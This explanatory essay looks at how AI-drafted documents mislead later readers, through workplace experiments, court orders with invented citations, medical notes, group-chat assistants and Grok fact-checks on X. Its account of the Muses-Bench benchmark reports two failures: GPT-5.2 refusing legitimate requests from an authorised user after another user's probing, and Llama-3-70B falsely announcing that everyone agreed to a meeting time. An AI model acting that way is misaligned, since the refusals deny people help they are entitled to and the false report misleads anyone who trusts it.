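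The respondents who searched for signs of human care often looked for stock phrases and long dashes, which are poor guides. Participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recognised 67.3 per cent of human-written posts but 43.0 per cent of those that AI had altered. They labelled altered posts "human" as often as "AI". They trusted posts altered by Gemma3:4b, a small model, less than those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found them harder to identify as AI-altered, so distrust of a text is not a reliable sign that a reader has detected AI in it.

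Those participants knew they were supposed to look. In ordinary correspondence, most people don't ask whether AI wrote a personal message, according to research described by the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan (2026). In a survey quoted by the Miami Herald, 77 per cent of respondents said they reviewed colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than fully human work. This finding is of limited use because people can take that extra care only when they know a colleague used AI.

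Polished writing also seems to make faults harder to find. Atlassian, which sells software for teams, gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk, with two flaws planted in it. The proposal included no plan for getting staff to use the new help site, and it measured success by visits to the site when the aim was fewer requests. One group read rough notes, another read an AI-polished version, and a third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

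Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22 per cent less likely than readers of the rough notes to flag the first flaw and 15 per cent less likely to flag the second. They were also 18 per cent less willing to offer criticism, but they spent 62 per cent more time on the document. They read more slowly and, judging by the figures, the polished version was also longer. Time spent on a document is therefore a bad measure of how well someone has checked it. Careful readers of a smooth text may put their effort into following the prose instead of asking what is missing.

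The draft label almost entirely removed the effect, whereas "please verify" drew complaints. A sender who writes "early draft" is asking for the reader's judgement on a plan that is still open, while one who writes "please verify" is asking the reader to do a factual check that the sender skipped. The flaws in Atlassian's proposal were also visible to anyone who thought about it, but a label would not help the director find a wrong price that looks right.

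Atlassian found that managers and people over 45 were largely immune to the effect. Experience offered less protection in an experiment by Adams et al. with 92 police supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which of 80 reports officers had written with AI help. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, and marked them down as incomplete in an area the tool could not cover because it worked only from a transcript. But they approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22 per cent.

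Two other sources offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revised abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI-written ones and felt more confident about their edits. Some software developers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) believe that reviewers approve AI-written code faster because it looks professional. They also complain that no one can explain why the code is written as it is, since no person had a design in mind. The developers' claims are opinions, and the AI-written abstracts may have been edited less because they needed less editing.

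### Lost hours and wrong decisions

The surveys provide decent evidence that bad AI-assisted documents waste time, but much less evidence about whether anyone acted on one and regretted it. Asking recipients better questions would not entirely solve this, because people can report workslop only after recognising it. A director who sees that the brief lacks substance spends two hours fixing it and can tell a researcher so. But if the director believes the brief and buys from the wrong supplier, they have nothing to report, and perhaps never will, because nobody finds out what supplier B would have delivered.

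Suppose 100 faulty briefs circulate in a company, and readers catch 60 of them, losing two hours on each. A survey would record 120 lost hours, but the 40 briefs nobody caught would still influence decisions. If better polish reduced the number caught to 45, the survey would record only 90 lost hours. The company would seem to have improved, even though 55 faulty briefs now influenced decisions. A fall in reported workslop is therefore good news only if the documents have improved.

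In the experiments, readers missed flaws or approved reports they had rated as less accurate, but the experiments ended before any purchase or policy followed. In the Melbourne survey, 56 per cent of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, but the survey doesn't show whether colleagues caught those mistakes before they had consequences.

Hiring is one of the few areas where researchers can follow readers through to a decision, and the results are mixed. Galdin and Silbert used their data to model a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers in the model hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. But they also paid lower wages and were very slightly better off overall, so most of the loss fell on able applicants. Cui and colleagues studied actual hiring in the months after the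 AI tool arrived and found no change in overall hiring or in how many jobs workers completed. The shift towards work histories may have protected employers, but a finance director reading a single brief from a new analyst has no such record to consult.

### When the sender has done the work

AI help does not necessarily leave the next person worse off. The strongest evidence comes from programming. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants were then randomly assigned some of that code and extended it without AI. The original developers who used AI finished in about 31 per cent less time at the median. The participants who inherited their code took about as long as those who inherited code written without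 AI, and produced code of similar quality.

Those developers were building the feature themselves with an assistant's help, which is quite different from forwarding a chatbot's answer. Code also differs from a brief because people can run it to see whether it works. The experiment dates from late 2024, before agents that write whole programs became common, so it provides little evidence about code that no person has worked through.

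The evidence of benefit is weaker for ordinary documents. Some of the Microsoft respondents welcomed AI when it helped a colleague write more clearly or pull the main points from a confusing set of emails and recorded calls. One interviewee valued a tool for finding unusual cases that people would normally miss, which could make a brief more complete. In the Melbourne survey, 58 per cent of employees said that AI at work had improved the quality of decisions. This figure is self-reported, like the complaints about workslop, so it deserves the same caution.

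AI does not always make writing clearer. In *Easy is Overrated*, Newport recounts that a task force at the journal *Organization Science* found that submissions had become much harder to read between January 2021 and January 2026. The task force blamed the longer words, heavier jargon and more complex sentences of AI writing. A Microsoft respondent said colleagues' technical designs had gone from "babblespeak with poor grammar to babblespeak with better grammar".

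The outcome probably depends largely on what the sender does with the draft. On Freelancer.com, workers sent most AI-written cover letters with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing a letter, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such applications. Editing may not explain the whole difference, since people presumably put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

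## What happens when AI errors enter court, medical and government documents?

A court order, medical record or police statement is harder to disregard than an analyst's brief to a finance director, because other people are supposed to act on it. A bailiff enforcing an eviction order relies on the judge who signed it rather than researching the law, and a nurse giving the drug listed in a patient's notes relies on the doctor who signed them rather than repeating the diagnosis.

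Courts have turned this reliance into a formal presumption. When someone appeals, the higher court assumes that the trial judge followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. This usually makes sense, since courts couldn't function if every judge had to redo the last one's work. But it also makes a false statement harder to challenge once it has moved from a lawyer's argument into a judge's order, even if nobody checked it.

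### From a lawyer's filing into a judge's order

Two invented court decisions entered the documents in a Georgia divorce case, which Watkins (2025) recounted for the state's Court of Appeals in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, "by publication", which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, saying she had moved to Texas and Esaam had not made a reasonable effort to find her.

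Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. After a hearing, the trial court refused to reopen the divorce in an order that cited two of the seven. Lynch had apparently drafted that order. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare such orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). The practice saves time, but it also means that text one side wrote to win an argument can become the court's own reasoning as soon as the judge signs it.

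Shahid appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch's reply did not address this and cited 15 cases, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant. Lynch used one of the invented cases to request attorney's fees. Watkins thought the pattern suggested generative AI but made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the trial court's order.

The presumption could have defeated Shahid's appeal because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court would normally accept the trial court's view of the evidence. She overcame this because anyone who looked up the two cases the order relied on could see that they did not exist. If the order had instead misdescribed two real cases, the defect would not have been visible on the face of the order, and her argument would have been harder to make.

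In June 2025, the appeal court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing on Shahid's request to reopen the case, which she had made 20 months earlier. Lynch had to pay her $2,500, the most the court's rules allowed. Lynch or the trial judge could have prevented this by searching for two case names.

Eleven days after the decision, a trial judge in Atlanta issued the Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025). It applies to lawyers and people who represent themselves, and covers proposed orders as well as briefs. Including proposed orders is sensible because they are the documents most likely to reach later readers with a judge's name on them.

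### Errors that began in judges' own chambers

Judges' staff also use AI. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, issued an emergency order blocking a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been part of the case. It also quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law and relied on declarations from four people who are nowhere in the record and may not exist.

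Lawyers for the state, who were well placed to notice the errors because they knew who was suing them and what their own law said, did so within two days. The court then replaced the original order on the public docket with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, without explaining the change. When the state asked it to restore the original alongside the new one, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The appeal judges could still see the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

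The corrected order still cited a court decision that does not exist. Mississippi Today, a news outlet, publicly questioned the citation that same month. Three months later, after a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the draft had reached the docket without his chambers' usual review.

On 22 October 2026 a federal appeal court cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and gave the case to a different judge. It did so partly because of the AI errors and partly because the majority thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The parties had spent 15 months on the case and had to continue before a judge who was new to it. Lawyers can be fined for filing invented cases, but the people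 in the case bear much of the burden when a judge issues them.

The other episode ended sooner. It involved a decision that the New Jersey federal judge Julien Neals issued on 30 June 2025 in a case involving the company CorMedix. Neals wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. His chambers banned this, but he had told staff the rule only verbally. He withdrew the decision as soon as someone alerted his chambers to the problem, which he said avoided irreparable harm to the parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors in the two judges' orders, including misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and fake quotations attributed to defendants.

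In both chambers, the judge was a third-party reader. A clerk or intern prompted the system, and the judge received a draft that looked like ordinary legal work. Neals did not know that AI was involved, so he had no particular reason to be suspicious.

Wingate told the Senate that his staff now print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. The rule should work well against invented cases, because there would be nothing to print. The printouts would also help a judge who reads them spot misdescribed cases. The rule would not catch a declaration attributed to a witness who never gave one, because someone would have to check the case file for it.

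### *Noland*, where neither side's lawyers noticed

*Noland v. Land* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) arose from an ordinary employment dispute. Sylvia Noland had worked as a leasing agent for the owners of an office building and an event space in Los Angeles. She sued them over unpaid wages, a $60,000 commission and other complaints. The trial court found no factual dispute that needed a trial and ruled for the owners, and Noland appealed.

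Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, wrote first drafts of the appeal briefs himself. He then used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI systems to check for errors, and filed them without reading the enhanced versions. The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more.

Most of the cases were real, which made the quotations more convincing. One passage, supposedly from the 2011 decision *Schimmel v. Levin*, explained why a party should not get a second chance to ask for judgment without a trial. This was the point Noland needed to make, but the real decision does not mention the subject. Anyone who searched only for the case name would have found the decision and might not have checked the quotation.

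The owners' lawyers had to answer the brief, so they had more reason than anyone to check the cases it cited. They apparently did not notice the fabrications until the judges, who had found them on their own, ordered Mostafavi to explain himself. This is partly understandable, because Noland's legal arguments were weak, and a lawyer can rebut a weak argument by citing the correct law without reading every case the other side cites.

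Mostafavi said he had not known AI systems could make up legal sources. The judges accepted that he had not meant to deceive them but pointed out that the problem had been in the news for years and that lawyers must read what they cite. They ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court, give his client a copy of the opinion, and confirm that he had done so. The State Bar also received a copy.

The court rejected Noland's appeal on its merits. It could have dismissed the appeal because of the fabrications, but it saw no sign that she had known about them. Deciding the appeal took extra work, because the judges had to hunt for cases that did not exist and then research the law without useful help from her side.

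The owners asked for their legal fees and got none as a sanction, although they did recover the ordinary costs of the appeal. The judges gave two reasons. The owners' lawyers had not alerted the court to the false quotations, and they had not filed a statement of what their fees were. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) reads this as making detection a best practice and a form of financial self-defence. Self-defence seems right, since a lawyer who spots a fake early now has a better claim to be paid for the trouble. But the judges did not say that lawyers have a duty to police their opponents, and their second reason would have been a problem for the owners even if their lawyers had spotted every fake. (Whether a writer owes anything to a stranger who relies on a document is a separate legal question.)

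### Asking another AI to check

Mostafavi had his briefs checked only by other AI systems. A lawyer in Louisiana made a similar mistake in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training. No person seems to have checked the corrected version, even though the clerk had caught such errors in the first draft.

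In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers produced copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had written those too. The copies looked like independent evidence that the cases existed, but they came from the same source as the citations.

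Software can still help check citations. A program that looks up each case in a legal database can establish whether the case exists, and one that compares a quotation with the full text can establish whether the quotation is accurate. A chatbot asked only whether a brief looks right may do neither. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that a lawyer in a 2026 appeal admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from the company behind Westlaw, and that the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal suppliers.

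Removing a false citation may not repair the document. In an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up. The edited version is arguably worse for a later reader, because the claims are still unfounded and the fake citations that would most easily have revealed this are gone.

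### Police and prosecutors

Readers tend to trust government documents more than others, partly because officials are supposed to have no private stake in the outcome. In July 2026, a US government lawyer opposed a petition from a man in immigration detention by citing *Taylor v. Hott*, with a volume, page number and quotation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026) reproduces Judge Hala Jarbou's account of checking the citation. She found a different case, about commercial arbitration, on the cited page. She then searched the same court's decisions for the case name and all federal cases for the quotation, and found neither.

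The citation did not affect the outcome for the detainee, because his bond had come back into effect and Jarbou dismissed the petition as no longer necessary. She imposed no sanction. But the government had used the invented case to argue that courts could not review this kind of decision. A judge who relied on the citation might have refused to hear the detainee's complaint, and he would have had to discover the mistake while in custody.

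In 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court after two AI-invented cases appeared in two extradition appeals. In November The Guardian reported that an acting senior prosecutor had relied on another fictitious case. These details come from GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's investigation. The newspaper found at least 25 cases involving AI-invented material in England and Wales in 2026. Its reporters had to look for them one by one because the authorities publish no figures.

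One case in that summary, which did not depend on an invented citation, involved a woman whose former husband had threatened her and her children with a knife. The police investigator gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of conversations with her and asked it to write her personal statement in strong, emotional language that would move the judge.

The statement might have misled the judge even if every detail was accurate. A judge reads a victim's statement to learn how the crime affected the victim, in the victim's own words, and the strength of the language is part of the evidence. Here that strength came at least partly from the officer's request, which the judge, like the finance director, cannot see. The result could affect a criminal sentence. Checking a legal database would not reveal the problem. The victim could say whether the words were hers, and someone with the transcript could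 compare it with the statement, but the problem is hard to detect from the statement alone.

Supervisors are supposed to check police documents before they reach a prosecutor, but those in the experiment by Adams et al. could not tell which reports involved AI. A prosecutor should therefore not assume from a supervisor's approval that anyone has compared an AI-assisted report with what happened.

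Outside government, a well-known name can make a document seem as trustworthy as an official one. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, 2026), published in June 2026, describes AI errors in a report from one of the world's largest accounting firms. Few readers will look up the references in such a report, because they generally assume that a firm of that size has already done so.

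### Medical notes and messages

In court, the opposing side benefits from finding a mistake. Medical records usually have no reader with that incentive, and the people who use them are often in a hurry.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a patient tells a hospital doctor that she stopped taking a blood thinner in March because it made her bleed. An AI system drafts a note from a recording of the conversation and writes that she "takes a blood thinner". The doctor signs it at the end of a long shift. Her family doctor reads the note and renews the prescription. A pharmacist then sees that the note and the prescription agree and is reassured, although the prescription was based on the error in the note.

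The hospital doctor had the best chance to catch the error, because the conversation was still fresh and the recording may still have existed. Every later reader of the note had less information to check it against. The patient also knew the truth, but she may never have read the note, or may have read it and assumed that "takes" was how doctors write.

An omission would be harder to catch. If the draft had left out the blood thinner and the bleeding, the family doctor would have had no false sentence to question and might have concluded that there had been no bleeding. Inferring that from an omission is much less reliable when a program selected what to include.

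When a patient receives an AI-drafted reply under a doctor's name, they will assume that the doctor wrote it, or at least read it carefully. They don't know how quickly the doctor approved the draft. They are also less able than the doctor to notice wrong advice, since they wrote to the clinic because they didn't know the answer.

The known cases come mainly from courts, in large part because most court decisions are public. Patient records are confidential, so outsiders cannot compile a public list of errors in them.

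### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began the best-known count of court cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin normally includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Most entries involve fake citations. The list leaves out accusations that no court accepted and false citations that no court noticed. At his discretion, Charlotin also includes some judges' decisions in which AI use is suspected but unconfirmed.

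The number therefore includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished, although people sometimes quote it as a count of punished lawyers. When Vaquill AI analysed the data on 12 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 entries then listed came from the United States. Of these US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. In 466 of the lawyers' entries, about four in five, nobody had identified the AI tool.

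Other lists cover single countries. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), a Canadian database held 284 decisions by 4 November, and 77 per cent of the proceedings examined had ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

Charlotin doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered. His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but the latest figures are probably too low. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases logged for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were presumably older decisions that had only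 just been found. In Canada, the count rose from 104 decisions in all of 2025 to 146 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

None of these figures gives an error rate, because no data are available on how many filings people wrote with AI or how many of those contained mistakes that nobody caught. The cases above suggest that whether a mistake gets caught depends heavily on the kind of mistake and on who is reading.

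| Document | Who let the error through | Who caught it | What the check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce order in *Shahid* | The husband's lawyer and the trial judge | The wife, on appeal | Searching for two case names |
| Wingate's emergency order | A law clerk and the judge | The state's lawyers, then a news outlet | Knowing the parties and the law, then looking up a case |
| Briefs in *Noland* | The lawyer who filed them and, apparently, the opposing lawyers | The appeal judges | Opening real cases and looking for the quotations |
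| Government filing on immigration detention | The government's lawyer | The judge | Turning to the cited page and running two searches |

In each of these examples, the reader who caught the error could check the text against an outside source, usually in a few minutes, and get a clear answer, such as whether a cited case exists. Checking whether a real judgment has been summarised fairly takes longer, because someone has to read it, and two competent lawyers may disagree. A reader can notice that a summary has left out an important exception only if they already know about the exception or go back to the source without any particular reason to.

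Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the legal website LawDistrict sorted 3,609 documented errors by type. Invented citations made up 53 per cent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. These shares may not reflect how often AI systems make each type of error, because misrepresentations are surely harder to catch than inventions. If readers caught 80 per cent of invented cases but only 20 per cent of misrepresented ones, every 53 inventions found would imply about 66 in total (53 / 0.8), and every 26 misrepresentations found would imply 130 (26 / 0.2). Misrepresentations would then be about twice as common as inventions, even though about half as many were documented. The two detection rates are made up for illustration.

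The falling count can therefore mislead in the same way as a fall in reported workslop. Models that look up real cases should invent fewer cases but may still summarise the real ones badly, and a judge or an opposing lawyer is least likely to notice those errors.

The legal system at least has a way to stop some known errors from spreading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes warnings that legal research platforms place on decisions that cite invented cases. Opinions such as *Shahid* list the fake cases by name, so without a warning, someone who searches for one of those names could take the result as confirmation that the case is real. Someone has to spot an error before a warning can be added, so the warnings cannot help with a bad paraphrase that no one has noticed.

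## Whom does an AI system answer in a group chat, a meeting or a public thread?

A judge or a family doctor usually receives an AI-assisted document after someone else has finished it. People in a group chat are there when the AI system answers and can challenge what it says, so the finance director would have been much better off in the same chat as the analyst. But the system has to work out which person it is answering, and an answer that is right for one person can be wrong for another.

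### An answer that suits only the person who asked

Three colleagues share a chat with an assistant while they plan a work trip to Istanbul. Lena mentions that she has a German passport. Two days later she asks whether she needs a visa, and the assistant replies, "No, you can stay for up to 90 days without one." Arun, who has an Indian passport, takes "you" to mean everyone on the trip, doesn't apply for a visa, and can't board the plane.

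The reply was correct for Lena. It left out her passport because she had already mentioned it, which would have been sensible in a private conversation. "With your German passport, you don't need a visa" is only a few words longer and would have warned Arun.

To write that sentence, a system has to keep track of who asked, whose circumstances matter and who else will read the answer. Everyone's words usually arrive in a single "user" message, which makes this little easier. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who wrote what: a phrase such as "Lena says", a name followed by a colon, and tags around each message. All three identify the writers but not the readers. If Arun has posted nothing and the software doesn't supply a list of members, the text the model receives doesn't show that he is there.

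Speech is harder still, because a microphone may pick up several people. Chen and colleagues note that an assistant may treat a bystander's words as its user's input. If Arun said near Lena's phone that he had an Indian passport, Lena might get the wrong advice.

### What group products show their members

OpenAI extended its pilot of group chats in ChatGPT to users worldwide in late November 2025, but since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to create or join one, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Members can still read their old chats, and those outside the UK can keep posting for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on.

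OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a product in which ChatGPT followed the discussion and replied when the context seemed to call for it. Members could always call on it by name. It did not use personal memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations, and it saved no new memories from the group. This protected members' privacy and meant that an answer could not depend on something ChatGPT had learned about a member in earlier private chats.

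When someone added people to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied it into the new group, so the newcomers received the earlier questions as well as the answers.

In a group chat, ChatGPT chose a model based partly on the subscription plan of the person it was answering, and members may not have noticed this. A member with a paid plan could rely on an answer from a model chosen for someone on the free plan.

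Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, works in the shared channels of Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that anyone in a channel can tag Claude to give it a task, and that Claude remembers relevant information from the channels it has joined. According to Anthropic's help pages, everyone in the channel can see the whole exchange, and anyone can redirect the work or take it over from a colleague. Claude can also post without a new request, for instance when it finishes a job.

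Readers who look back through the thread can see what Claude was told, but a manager in a hurry may read only the final post. If Lena asks for a comparison of all suppliers and Arun later tells Claude to leave out the Turkish ones, that manager may take the post for a complete comparison, even though Arun's instruction is further up the thread.

Claude's notes are harder to inspect by scrolling. Anthropic separates the notes for each channel, the notes for the whole workspace and the notes from one-to-one messages. If a public channel becomes private, the notes Claude has already saved to the workspace stay there unless the organisation's administrator deletes them. An answer in one channel may therefore depend on a remark in another channel that some readers have never opened.

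Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, is designed for individual users. According to Slack, it has access to the same information as the person asking, including private material, and users can build up its memory of how they work. The exchanges are private, though Slack has advertised tagging Slackbot in channels as "coming soon". If a user pastes a Slackbot answer into a channel, colleagues may be unable to open the messages it was based on.

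### How well models handle several users

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench to test how well models handle several users at once. Each simulated user has a level of authority, private information and their own goals. The model sees what the users choose to share and tries to serve them all, putting senior users first in a conflict and releasing restricted information only to people with permission.

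In the instruction task, a chief executive might tell the model to halt a project and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. The score for choosing penalises both accepting invalid requests and missing valid ones. If five requests are valid and a model accepts four, of which three are valid, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or about 67 out of 100.

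In the access task, the model guards a resource such as a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse an engineer who falsely claims to have permission. In the meeting task, it must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, but some people say when they are free only if the model asks.

| What the model had to do | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
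| Choose the right requests | 97.3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Carry them out | 93.4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Keep restricted information from the wrong people | 100.0 | GPT-5.2 |
| Give authorised people what they ask for | 97.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Arrange a meeting | 80.1 | GLM-5.3 |

No model did best on every measure. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but scored only 61.2 for helping people who had permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped nearly all of those people but scored 77.3 for keeping secrets. GLM-5.3 had the highest average score, 90.5.

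When users' requests conflicted, accuracy in following instructions fell from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent for GLM-5.3, from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol, and from 86 to 62 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of the difficulty of these tasks seems to come from keeping track of separate people. Yang and colleagues repeated the meeting task with a single organiser, who answered from the same calendars on everyone's behalf, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tried. GPT-5.2, for instance, rose from 63.0 to 94.4 per cent in the version where people stated their availability at the start.

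Other users in a conversation can also affect the answers a person gets. When the team removed the other users from the access task, GPT-5.2's score for helping authorised users rose from 60.3 to 99.5. An engineer's attempts to get salary data seem to have made the model refuse legitimate requests from the head of human resources too.

Muses-Bench measures obedience to instructions, access control and coordination, but not whether bystanders are misled. The assistant in the Istanbul example could have scored perfectly, since no instructions conflicted and no secret leaked. The benchmark's closest case is a meeting in which an older model, Llama-3-70B, announced that everyone had agreed, although one participant had explicitly said the time was impossible. Anyone who read only the announcement would have believed it. Another AI model simulated the users, and real colleagues might have objected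 sooner.

### Notes for people who missed the meeting

AI meeting notes matter most to people who weren't there. Suppose Arun says in a meeting, "We could drop supplier B if the audit goes badly," and the notes record that Lena decided to drop supplier B. The notes name the wrong speaker, omit the condition, and present a suggestion as a decision. A purchasing manager who missed the meeting reads them and cancels an order.

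Arun and Lena could both have corrected the notes from memory, but they have little reason to read about a meeting they have just left. The purchasing manager needs the notes but has no memory of the meeting to check them against. If people read only the notes they need, the mistake will tend to reach those who can't recognise it.

The wrong name does some harm of its own, because a decision by the head of purchasing carries more weight than a trainee's idea. But it is also the error people are most likely to notice. If the purchasing manager asks Lena about the cancellation, she will say that she never proposed it. If the notes had correctly named Arun, he might have confirmed that he had talked about dropping supplier B, without realising that the manager didn't know about the audit.

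A recording can settle both points if someone kept it and is willing to search it, but the purchasing manager would have to listen to the whole recording to find an objection the notes left out.

### Grok's replies to strangers

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in the thread, where other people can read the reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. About 18 per cent of the requests asked Grok to verify something. Grok took a median of 2.7 minutes to respond.

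The median reply received 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues conclude that the person who asked is the main consumer of these answers. They are right that most replies don't spread, but one person is unlikely to view the same reply 44 times, so much of even this small audience is probably onlookers. The median also doesn't show how widely the most popular replies spread.

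The person who tags Grok may not want to know the answer. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. An AI model classified 24.4 per cent of them as rhetorical or containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post, so the answer is meant for that person and everyone else reading. Others may use it to avoid a fight. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, examined 100 corrections and found that using Grok was associated with different social responses from confronting the other user directly.

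Grok's accuracy is difficult to judge because professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared Grok's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time, and they agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time. In updated figures for 188 posts, cited by Wack and Warren, the two rates are almost equal, at 57.9 and 59.3 per cent. These figures therefore don't show that Grok is wrong in more than four answers out of ten. But people reading the thread see only one verdict and may not realise that experts would have disagreed.

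They might also have seen a different verdict if the asker had tagged another chatbot. Grok and Perplexity, an AI search tool that also answered requests on X, agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated. One rated the claim true and the other rated it false in 13.6 per cent of those posts.

Onlookers often have little to check the verdict against. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8 per cent mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

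Even so, readers take these verdicts seriously. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. Responses split along party lines when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Like onlookers in a public thread, participants read fact-checks they had not requested. A wrong fact-check can probably persuade such readers too.

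Grok's record as a wartime fact-checker is mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during that year's Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Even a correct answer may reach too few people. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew more than 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted the video was real and tagged Grok to prove it, but Grok contradicted him. Anyone who watched the video without opening the replies would have missed Grok's answer.

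### Does anyone in the group check?

A group has more people who might catch a mistake, but each may leave it to the others. If $n$ people each check independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one checks is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for a user who asks several times.

If five people each checked an answer half the time, as they would when reading alone, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one of them caught an error that checking could reveal. If the presence of the others reduced each person's chance of checking to 10 per cent, the group's chance would fall to 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent for a lone reader.

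| People in the group | Lowest individual chance of checking at which the group still matches the lone reader |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 3% |

A large group can therefore catch mistakes even when many of its members don't check the answer. However, people rarely decide independently whether to check. If Lena replies "great, thanks" to the answer about visas, Arun may assume she has looked it up, when she has only read it. Whoever finds a mistake must also post the correction where the others will see it, and some of them may already have left the conversation.

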